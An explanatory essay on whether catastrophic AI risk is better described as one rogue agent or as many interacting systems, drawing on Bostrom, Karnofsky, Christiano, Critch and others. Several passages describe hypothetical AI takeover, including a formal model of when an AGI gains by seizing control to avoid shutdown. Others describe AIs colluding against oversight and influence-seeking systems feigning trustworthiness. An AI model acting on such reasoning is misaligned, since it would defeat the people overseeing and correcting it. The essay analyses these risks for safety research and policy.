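# Describing AI risk as one agent or as many interacting systems

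## What it means to describe AI risk as one agent or as many systems

Researchers, officials and journalists who warn that artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm tend to describe the danger in one of two ways. In a single-agent framing, the harm comes from one unified AI system with aims of its own. (An agent, here, is any system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions.) In a distributed framing, the harm comes from many AI systems, developers and institutions interacting, even if none of them intended it. The choice of framing may affect how worried people are, which laws they want and which dangers specialists prepare for.

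An invented power failure makes the contrast concrete. Told as the act of one AI, it might go like this:

> On a hot July evening, the AI system that balances a regional grid cuts power to two million people, because a blackout will stop its operators from replacing it. This takes four minutes, and the operators see what is happening after one minute but cannot lock the system out.

Told as the result of several companies' systems, it might go like this:

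> Over a summer, three AI systems from different companies keep adjusting to one another: a utility's demand forecaster, a battery firm's trading program and a car-charging network's scheduler. Each does the job its owner bought it for, but together they use up the grid's reserve. Nobody notices until it is gone, and two million people lose power on a hot July evening.

The outcome is the same in both. Nearly everything else differs, and the number of AIs is only part of it.

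| Feature | Told as one agent | Told as many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Instances (running copies of a model) | One | At least three |
| Distinct models | One | Three |
| Developers | One | Three |
| Speed | Four minutes | A summer |
| Intent | The AI aims at the blackout | Nobody aims at it |
| Notice | Operators see it under way but cannot stop it | Nobody sees it until too late |

Someone who finds the first version more frightening could be reacting to any row of that table, or to several at once.

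Specialists group these features together too. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sorted six commonly discussed risks along seven dimensions, including "polarity", which is whether a risk involves one agent or several, and linearity, which is whether the harm follows a straight causal chain or arises through feedback and cascades. Chin classified sudden loss of control to an AI, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as single-agent and linear, and gradual loss of control as multi-agent, non-linear and unintentional. Every single-agent risk in the scheme is linear, and every multi-agent risk is non-linear. These are one person's judgements about six chosen examples, so they are better evidence of how people group the features than of how the features go together in the world. Chin also observes that people commonly think of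 AI risk in terms of one independent tool or agent. The three risks labelled single-agent are the ones leading AI companies typically test their models for.

### Where the features come apart

Whether an AI system counts as one or many depends on what is being counted. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (the model plus its instructions and tool permissions), and the running process. One configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once. Suppose a utility puts a copy of one model in each of a thousand substations, and the copies black out the region. The blackout involves a thousand instances, one model and one developer. One reason to describe the copies as a single AI is that they all share any flaw in the model. But each copy acts on readings from its own substation and may interfere with the others, which is a reason to describe them as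 a thousand AIs.

Philosophers disagree about which of these units is the individual. One candidate is the hardware running the model, but a single chip can process several conversations in parallel, and several machines can take turns serving one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) instead favours a "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. But some services switch models in the middle of a conversation. On this view, such a conversation contains two individuals, even though the user sees one chat window and deals with one company.

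Several AI systems may also count as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and notes that AI systems from different companies can work together seamlessly. If the forecaster, the trading program and the scheduler had been pursuing a shared plan, they could arguably be called one agent with three developers. An investigator might struggle to find out whether they had, because nobody can yet read a system's goals from the billions of numbers that make it up, and the investigator would have to infer them from its behaviour.

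The speed of a failure is also only loosely tied to whether it involves one agent or many systems. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the selling by high-frequency trading algorithms that followed it. This was a distributed failure, involving many programs and no plan to crash the market, yet it happened visibly and within minutes. Chin uses the crash as the precedent for *gradual* loss of control, on the ground that the shift to automated trading had taken years. Whether the event counts as fast or slow therefore depends on whether the account starts with the sell order or with that earlier shift.

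A lone grid controller with a faulty sensor could cause the blackout unintentionally, and several systems could collude to cause it. Chin's sudden loss of control requires an AI competent enough to carry out a catastrophic plan, but leaves open whether it acts intentionally. Whether anyone notices in time is another separate question. Chin's precedent for the sudden case is the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the plotters coordinated covertly before they moved. A single AI could also prepare unseen for months. The coup is an odd precedent for a single-agent risk because many soldiers carried it out, and its use here suggests how easily people treat a coordinated group as one actor.

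### What kind of framing this is

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone describes a matter, or by which part of it they stress. Brugman (2025) divides frames into two kinds in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. Equivalence frames put the same fact in different words, such as "two-thirds of voters support the policy" and "one-third of voters do not". Emphasis frames select different facts about the same issue, such as the moral or the economic consequences of families losing their homes.

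Describing AI risk as one agent or as many systems is a choice of emphasis frame. A writer discussing AI risk in general can focus on the rogue controller or on the three companies' programs, since both are part of the subject. But as accounts of one particular blackout, the two versions differ in more than emphasis, because they contradict each other. People who respond to them differently aren't necessarily making a mistake, because they have learned different things.

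The example of the thousand substations comes closest to an equivalence frame, because "one AI running at a thousand sites" and "a thousand AIs running the same software" could describe exactly the same facts. But the choice between logically equivalent wordings can still convey information. For example, a speaker who mentions the two-thirds in favour, and not the one-third against, hints at which side they are on.

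Brugman reports that about nine in ten frames in past experiments on political communication were emphasis frames. Critics object that such experiments mix the effect of presentation with the effect of content. Defenders reply that politicians and journalists mostly frame by emphasis, so a study restricted to equivalent wordings would miss most of what the public hears. Both points hold for AI risk, so a realistic comparison of the one-agent and many-systems descriptions is hard to interpret.

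### What a survey experiment can show

Researchers usually measure a framing effect with a survey experiment. They randomly assign respondents to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the texts, plus some random noise.

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, lists several ways a survey experiment can go wrong. Respondents may skim the text, or the text may be too weak to affect them. They may already have encountered its message, which is a real worry with rogue machines because films have featured them for decades. The results may also not hold outside the survey. In one case the guide cites, information about corruption had very different effects on support for incumbent politicians in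 survey experiments and in field experiments in the same setting.

Randomisation shows that the text made a difference, but not which belief it changed. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) demonstrated this in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They had 3,080 Americans read about an unnamed country developing nuclear weapons, and told some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the simplest version of the text, those told it was a democracy also thought it was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be a US ally. The text mentioned none of these things, but readers assumed them because they usually go with democracy.

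A text about "one AI" would presumably work the same way. Readers may add the speed and the hostile intent even if the researcher has left both out. Asking people to treat the case as abstract did not help in the democracy experiment. Spelling out details reduced false inferences about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. A story in which something close to chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy worked best. In it, an assassin's bullet either kills the president, and the army takes over, or only wounds him, and democracy survives. The equivalent for the number of AIs is not obvious. These false inferences do not always invalidate the conclusion. Dafoe and colleagues found that readers were less willing to attack a democracy whichever version they had read.

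The result of such an experiment usually comes as an effect size, most often Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare a study that used a 7-point scale with one that used a 9-point scale. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary. An intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would be worth having even at *d* = 0.1. Typical effect sizes also differ between fields. For social psychology, *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives 0.15, 0.36 and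 0.65 as small, medium and large.

You can convert *d* into the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random person from the other group. With no effect, that chance is 50%. At *d* = 0.5 it is about 64%, and *Investigative Interviewing Research* reports that the two groups' scores still overlap by about 80%. So a "medium" effect can shift an average but tell you little about any one person.

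For *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman surveyed 3,510 Americans in January 2020 about four issues, including access to hospitals. Some respondents read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate emergency care, and others read that 20% live too far away. Across the four issues, the negative wording raised anger from 3.06 to 3.73 on a 7-point scale. That is a *d* of about 0.36, or roughly a 60% chance that a randomly chosen reader of the negative version is angrier than a randomly chosen reader of the positive one. Worry and perceived seriousness rose somewhat less, and the priority people wanted the government to give the problem rose least. A separate set of respondents read about a problem and a policy to address it, either both in positive terms or both in negative terms. Support for the policy was almost identical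 under the two wordings.

So a description can make people more worried without changing what they want done. This evidence comes from one study of equivalence frames on familiar domestic issues, and emphasis frames may behave differently, but it is reason enough not to infer policy preferences from a measure of concern. The wider literature also suggests that framing effects are limited. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames.

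### Three questions and three positions

Does describing AI risk as one agent rather than as many systems change how concerned the public is or which policies people prefer? Does it shape experts' threat models, their accounts of who or what would cause a harm and by which steps? Chin avoids the term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

There is no direct evidence on any of the three. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of agents in an AI scenario while holding the rest fixed. Surveys have covered related questions but not this comparison. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for instance, examines how Americans' perception of AI risk relates to their trust in government, companies and AI systems and to the regulation they support. The available evidence is indirect: some experiments change several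 rows of the table at once, and others concern threats other than AI. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, describes one experiment about crime. Participants who read of crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. Most participants in both groups still favoured law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

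People hold at least three positions on which description to use, since there is little to settle the question. Some defend describing the risk as a single agent because they expect the worst outcomes in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a unipolar future, where one system or its owner holds decisive power, rather than in a multipolar one, where several hold comparable power. Others think distributed scenarios deserve more attention. One such scenario is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. Another is patchwork AGI, in which general capability arises from many narrower agents working together. Still others would name the companies involved under either description. Their account of the blackout would begin with the utility that put software in charge of its grid and the firm that sold the software.

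## The case for describing a single agent

People who describe AI danger as the act of one agent can still expect more than one AI to exist. They usually claim that either one AI will get far ahead of the rest or several will act together, and that people would face a single opponent in both cases.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a companion web page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they call it plausible that one AI will use a breakthrough to dominate its competitors and control the world. They add that if there are several AIs, they might build a joint successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

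### How one system could pull ahead

The single-agent case uses two terms from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. A *singleton* is a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government, a dictator or an AI. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom argues that an AI would be less likely to hold back, because human organisations are uncertain, internally divided and often content with a moderate amount of what they want. An AI that simply maximised some goal would have fewer of these restraints.

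A lot depends on how fast AI improves. If it went from human-level ability to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) within days or weeks, Bostrom thought two projects were unlikely to be close enough to make the transition together. If it took decades, several probably would. MIRI expects the transition to be quick, and cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one.

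A lead could also grow. Suppose two labs are six months apart and AI ability doubles every six months. The leader is then always twice as capable as the follower. But suppose AI does the research that improves AI, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: six months, three months, about six weeks, about three weeks. After a little over eleven months, the leader has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable as when it started. The follower, which started six months later, has not doubled once.

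The halving is invented, and shortages of chips or slow physical experiments could prevent anything like it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also report the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived, because a follower that steals the leader's model would catch up overnight. They discuss the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and reply that people guessing at what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That comparison gives equally good reason to distrust confident claims about a superintelligence's limits and confident claims that its lead would be decisive.

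The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that superintelligence carries a significant chance of human extinction, but argues in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that people might design one to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Such a system could have a decisive advantage and not use it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody knows how to build an AI that wants good things for people, so nobody can build a humble one either.

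Bostrom gave multipolar outcomes a chapter of their own, but did not find them reassuring. If owners can copy digital workers cheaply, competition could push wages below what a human needs to live on, and the human population could shrink as the horse population did after the tractor. He also thought a multipolar world might not last, because its members could unify by treaty or a group of copies with shared goals could outcompete everyone else. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano have since described futures in which people lose control without any such unification.

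### Why many AIs might act as one

The simplest reason to treat many AIs as one is that they may be copies of one another. *AGIs as collectives* points out that even a developer who trains a single AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn.

Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies there could be in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

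$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years},$$

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. None of the copies needs to be smarter than a capable human. If they could earn money, rent more hardware and work together against people, Karnofsky thinks civilisation would be in trouble.

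Karnofsky's argument is weakest where it assumes that the AIs would "work together". *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that this requires fluid coordination across the whole population of AIs, which Karnofsky takes as a premise. He does so openly, because he wants to show that the AIs could win if they tried, and he leaves why they would try for later. But that premise is most of what is in dispute between the two framings. Three hundred million copies that each care only about their own customer's task aren't obviously one agent, even though they run the same software.

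#### Shared flaws

Copies of a model can fail together without coordinating. They share any flaw in the model, so an input that fools one will probably fool the others.

Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is

$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail whenever one does, which is 10% of the time. The other nine safeguards add nothing.

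Partly correlated failures also remove most of the benefit of having many safeguards. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If something defeats all of them at once on 1% of occasions, and their other failures are independent, then all ten fail together about 1% of the time. That is a hundred million times as often as if all their failures were independent, and about as often as two independent safeguards would fail together.

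So a utility that installs ten copies of one model to check each other's work may gain much less safety than it expects. This supports counting the copies as one *point of failure*, but it does not show that they are one *agent*. Ten locks with the same manufacturing defect will all open to the same burglar, even though locks have no intentions. The difference may not matter to a safety engineer, but a reader who hears "a single AI" will probably imagine a single will directing the copies.

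#### Coordination

Yudkowsky extends the argument to AIs that are not copies. The economist Robin Hanson reads him as saying that all AGIs would merge into a single system, and finds that quite implausible. *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* responds by quoting Yudkowsky, who imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals and expected them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. One of his reasons was that humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part in deals between superintelligences. The claim that they would cooperate is weaker than the claim that they would merge, and easier to defend.

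Two AIs might gain more by building a joint successor than by fighting. Suppose they are equally strong and want the same resources, and a fight would destroy a fifth of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each expects 40% from fighting. If they build a successor that gives each side's goals an equal share, each gets 50%. Human rivals could also gain from a deal but still go to war, partly because neither can trust the other to keep it. Two AIs might avoid this problem if each could inspect the successor's code. They might also understand each other better, as *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that they would exchange neural representations directly instead of reducing a messy concept to one word.

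But a method that lets AIs read each other's intentions might let people read them too. Techniques for inspecting a model would help its owner at least as much as its rivals, and it isn't clear why AIs belonging to competing companies could read each other's intentions if the companies couldn't. The argument is therefore most convincing for AIs that are much smarter than any person or tool overseeing them, and much less convincing for systems near human level.

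Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as an existential risk that would remain even if each system did what its developer wanted. A single-agent description leaves out this risk. One proposed remedy for bargaining failure is for the developers to build a single joint system.

#### Could AIs keep each other in check?

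Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* that if you can't get one AI to do good work for you, adding more is unlikely to help. Many people hope that rival AIs would restrain each other, as rival states or branches of government sometimes do. In response, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children can reward informers from a chest of treasure, but this works only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

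That is wrong as a general rule. Two unreliable guards are better than one as long as they don't fall asleep at the same time, and banks protect money with staff they don't fully trust. Yudkowsky and Soares's real objection is to the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Guards can agree to fall asleep together if they stand to gain from it, so collusion would return the ten safeguards to the correlated case in the calculation. Karnofsky replies to the balance-of-power objection in a similar way. He argues that if AIs have goals different from humans' and are willing to coordinate, what matters is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans.

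This dispute depends on whether the systems' failures are independent. An overseer could try to keep them independent by using models with different training, giving them no channel to communicate, and rewarding them for reporting each other. No one knows whether these measures would work against superintelligent systems, but they may be quite useful before such systems exist.

### One agent is easier to model

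Some researchers start with a single agent for the more practical reason that they can do the mathematics. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models one AGI facing one unified human authority. The AGI earns a reward *r* at every time step while it runs, and at each step the humans may shut it down permanently, with probability *p*. The AGI values a reward one step later at a fraction *γ* (gamma) of the same reward now, so a far-sighted AGI has a *γ* close to 1.

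If it cooperates indefinitely, its expected total reward is

$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

It can instead seize control. This costs it *C* once, and from the next step onwards it collects its reward with no risk of shutdown:

$$V_{\text{confront}} = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With *r* = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 and confrontation is worth 99 minus the AGI's losses from it. The AGI does better by seizing control if those losses are less than about 49. A short-sighted AGI with *γ* = 0.5 would never seize control, even with a 50% risk of shutdown at every step.

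Saklakov then lets the humans respond. If both sides know that the AGI would lose nothing by confronting the humans, they have reason to shut it down first, the AGI has reason to act before they do, and there is no stable peace. Peace is possible only if the AGI would lose by confronting them. An AGI whose values make betrayal a large loss for it would meet this condition.

The model is clear partly because it leaves things out. For instance, it assumes that takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead meant permanent shutdown, the far-sighted AGI in the example, facing a takeover cost of 1, would need a better than 52% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Other AIs could raise that chance by helping the AGI or lower it by defending against it. Saklakov discusses several AGIs and several human factions only informally, and leaves the formal analysis to future work.

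Ease of modelling is not evidence that a case is likely. Saklakov defends the one-agent result as a necessary first step, because a single AGI with something to gain from takeover could destabilise a world with many AGIs. He conjectures this but does not prove it. Even if it's true, he thinks aligning each AI individually would probably not be enough, because well-behaved AIs could still fight each other over resources.

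### One agent is easier to explain

A story about one agent is easier to tell because it needs only one character and one motive. The AI that blacks out the region to avoid being replaced can be described in a sentence. The three programs that use up the grid's reserve take a paragraph to explain, and a listener may still ask who was responsible. Psychologists also have some evidence that people fear focused enemies more than diffuse dangers. Writers on AI risk tell single-agent stories too. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another of the book's companion pages, Soares tells a parable in which one AI breaks out, burns the biosphere for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches.

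The argument that many AIs would collapse into one is harder to get across. Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, thinks the claim that AIs would coordinate with each other and not with people is probably true but not very persuasive. He prefers to argue that attack is easier than defence. Another AI could cut the power to the AI guarding your home or fry its processor with a laser, so to protect you reliably, the guard would have to monitor and control a huge part of the world. So even if there are many AIs, a loyal defender ends up looking like a singleton.

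People may not believe the easy story. Karnofsky says many people find the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild", and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A defender could answer that a more detailed story would remedy this.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is the best-known scenario of this kind. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which by March 2027 is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. Its successor, Agent-4, runs as 300,000 copies, but the scenario treats it as one character with one plan, which is to make the next model loyal to itself. The story has two endings, depending on whether a committee decides to keep using Agent-4. In the ending where it does, the American AI and its Chinese rival agree to build a common successor, so one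 AI ends up in charge even though the two countries were competing.

"AI 2027" says it uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and it places OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. That lead matters more to the plot than the fictional name, because if three companies were level, no single committee's vote could decide the ending. Kokotajlo doesn't insist on exactly one AI. Rodriguez, who interviewed him in September 2025, describes his concern as a world where a handful of superintelligent systems effectively control everything, including robot armies and the information people see. With so few systems, the single-agent story is a fair simplification if they cooperate, but misleading if they fight.

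### Policies that follow from this picture

If the danger is one system crossing a threshold of ability, governments should try to stop anyone from building it and be ready to switch it off. People who hold this picture tend to favour:

- Licensing or halting the largest training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to back off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future. In LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the argument is that a pause on more powerful systems would buy time for technical and governance breakthroughs.
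- International agreements with verification, since a halt in one country does little if another carries on. Kokotajlo's preferred future, which he gives odds of roughly 25–30%, includes checks built into hardware to enforce such agreements.
- Emergency shutdown powers, so that an authority can cut off a dangerous system before it has secured itself.

Limits on the largest training runs would do nothing to prevent the second version of the blackout, because a demand forecaster, a trading program and a charging scheduler could all be far too small to need a licence. Supporters of the limits can reply that the threshold is right for the worst case, since society can recover from such failures but not from a hostile superintelligence. That reply assumes that distributed failures will stay recoverable, which people who worry about gradual disempowerment deny.

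In Saklakov's model, the AGI's only motive for seizing control is the risk of being shut down, which has probability *p* at each step. If *p* is zero, confrontation always leaves the AGI worse off. If *p* rises from 1% to 10%, the far-sighted AGI will accept a takeover cost of about 90, up from 49. A government that announces it may shut the AGI down at any time could therefore make a takeover attempt more likely, unless it also makes takeover likely to fail. But in the model the risk of shutdown is the same however the AGI behaves, whereas a real authority could promise to shut down only systems that misbehave. Saklakov suggests jointly monitored off-switches, reasoning that countries that trust each other not to misuse AI can keep the risk of shutdown low.

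The same picture can also lead to the opposite policy, because a government that expects the first superintelligence to control the world may conclude that it must get there first. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both as signs of a race that they consider profoundly dangerous, partly because the winner might lose control of what it had built. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that a credible expectation of an imminent AGI takeover would itself be an existential risk, since nuclear-armed states might strike first to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that still looked harmless, but think it might if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving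 itself.

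## The case for describing many interacting systems

Some writers expect AI to spread through the economy as many systems with many owners, whereas a government that races to build the first superintelligence assumes there will be one system to gain or lose control of. These writers think people could lose control of the whole even if each owner kept control of their own part, but they disagree about how badly the individual systems would have to behave for that to happen.

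### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could reach superintelligent ability without anyone building a superintelligent agent. AI gradually takes over tasks that people do, including the tasks that make up AI research, such as testing designs, tuning settings and searching for better training methods. This speeds up AI research. The improvement happens across a whole research industry, and no AI has to rewrite itself. The industry's products are services, one of which is developing new services. Drexler calls the result *comprehensive AI services*.

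A superintelligent translation service might know more history and chemistry than any human, because translating some texts requires it. But each job begins with a text and ends with a translation, and nothing in the job rewards gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

Drexler also disputes the argument that many capable AIs would amount to one agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one. A customer can ask one service to find faults in another's plan, and a critic that works as a fixed function can't adapt its answers to suit the planner. This protection lasts only while people keep the services that simple. Drexler concedes that people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, and considers this a particularly difficult problem.

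Some of Drexler's forecast is out of date. He saw little advantage in training one system on very different tasks, but companies did that with large language models, and one model now translates, writes programs and holds conversations. Organisations are also rapidly deploying AI agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026). Drexler did expect agents with limited tasks, and he did not think a world of services would be safe, because the services could help criminals, please people while harming them, or interact so that together they behave like an agent nobody designed.

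### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes another way useful services could take society in a direction nobody chose. Some goals are much easier to measure than others. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because Bob's response shows whether a tactic worked. It can't use trial and error to learn how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well.

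As AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals, institutions gradually shift towards those goals. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first this could mean preventing crime, but eventually it means hiding failures and suppressing complaints. People notice some of these problems and correct the measures. In time these corrections become too complicated for people to make, so they hand the task to AI that also pursues measurable goals. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

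The other half of Christiano's account ends more violently. Training searches through huge numbers of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence may score well, because good work earns it more responsibility. Testing for trustworthiness doesn't weed out such systems if they are clever enough to act trustworthy. They stay helpful until society depends too heavily on automation to recover from its failure. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a few failures, which cause others. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems remain, and people can't remove them.

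This half fits neither framing neatly. It involves many systems and needs no shared plan, but the systems turn on people at about the same time, as a single hostile agent would. Christiano thinks the worry is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, and he expects an outcome closer to the familiar single-AI story if progress is fast enough. Both halves also depend on people failing to achieve *intent alignment*, that is, to build AI that tries to do what they want.

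On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating to such systems to hiring 100 billion employees. If the humans later wanted to reverse the decision, the employees would not want them to, and by then they would be doing almost all the work in the world.

### Harm without a culprit

People could also end up worse off if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose ten firms can each automate a decision. Automating gains a firm 3, but costs every one of the ten firms 1, itself included. The cost might be lost sales, if each firm lays off workers who used to buy from all ten. If *k* of the other nine firms automate, the tenth firm's result is

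$$\text{automate: } 3-(k+1) = 2-k \qquad\qquad \text{hold back: } -k$$

Each does better by 2 if it automates, whatever the others do, so all ten automate. Each then gains 3 and loses 10, ending at −7. If none had automated, each would have stayed at 0.

It's hard to say which firm is to blame. Each caused a tenth of every firm's loss, and if only one firm had held back, it would have ended at −9.

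The result depends on the numbers. If each firm's automation cost every firm 0.2 instead of 1, all ten would end at +1, and automation would be good for everyone. With ten firms and a gain of 3, the trap exists only if the cost to each is between 0.3 and 3. So the example shows that this kind of harm is possible, but not that AI will cause it.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a similar trap on the scale of the world economy. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also hardly matters who walks in front.

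In Critch's main story, the "Production Web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. The public gets cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, so nobody can easily show a court that the companies have done harm. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies to survive. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

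Critch then retells the story with some roles changed. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate and keep up with the trading. Each version ends the same way, and closing one company would not prevent that outcome because the others would still be under pressure to automate. Critch therefore adds competitive pressure to Christiano's account as another problem to address. Critch still considers giving the AIs better goals valuable and arguably necessary.

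Some of the stories unfold quickly. In one, two countries each have a system that retaliates automatically against a perceived attack, and a single malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, there are five automated trading organisations on day 30, and by day 150 such organisations have deals with almost every major company.

A sceptic could ask why a company run by well-aligned AI would use up the oxygen its own shareholders breathe. The Production Web doesn't explain this, because its companies have opaque goals left over from training, but the ten-firm example does. In that example, every firm's shareholders are worse off than if no firm had automated, but a firm that stopped alone would make its own shareholders even poorer. However, an AI that served its shareholders well would have a reason to seek a deal with the other nine firms, and might be good at finding one.

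### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects such catastrophes to harms that AI already causes. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals routinely break into household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

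In Critch's story, one pressure acts everywhere, whereas in Kasirzadeh's, several kinds of harm make each other worse. For example, propaganda can stop people from agreeing on what to do about lost jobs. If Kasirzadeh is right, people who work on surveillance or misinformation are partly working on the same problem as people who worry about human extinction.

Somebody presumably launches the cyberattack in this scenario and is partly to blame, but the attack is fatal because of the damage that came before it. The hardest part to accept is that nobody could recover. Kasirzadeh notes that past civilisations collapsed without destroying humanity, but replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but not that a global crisis would be permanent, since most economies recovered from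 it.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that requires neither a triggering event nor a disobedient AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. It puts at least as much weight on these systems' need for people to run them, which AI could remove.

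US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Companies sell to people who have money, and people mostly have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, less of the money reaches workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. People who expect AI to take over a skill also have less reason to learn it, which reinforces the process. Rising pay wouldn't be a reliable sign of safety. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

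Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AIs also create, spread and consume culture, and what they write can then become training data for later AIs. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, though the actual harm was small.

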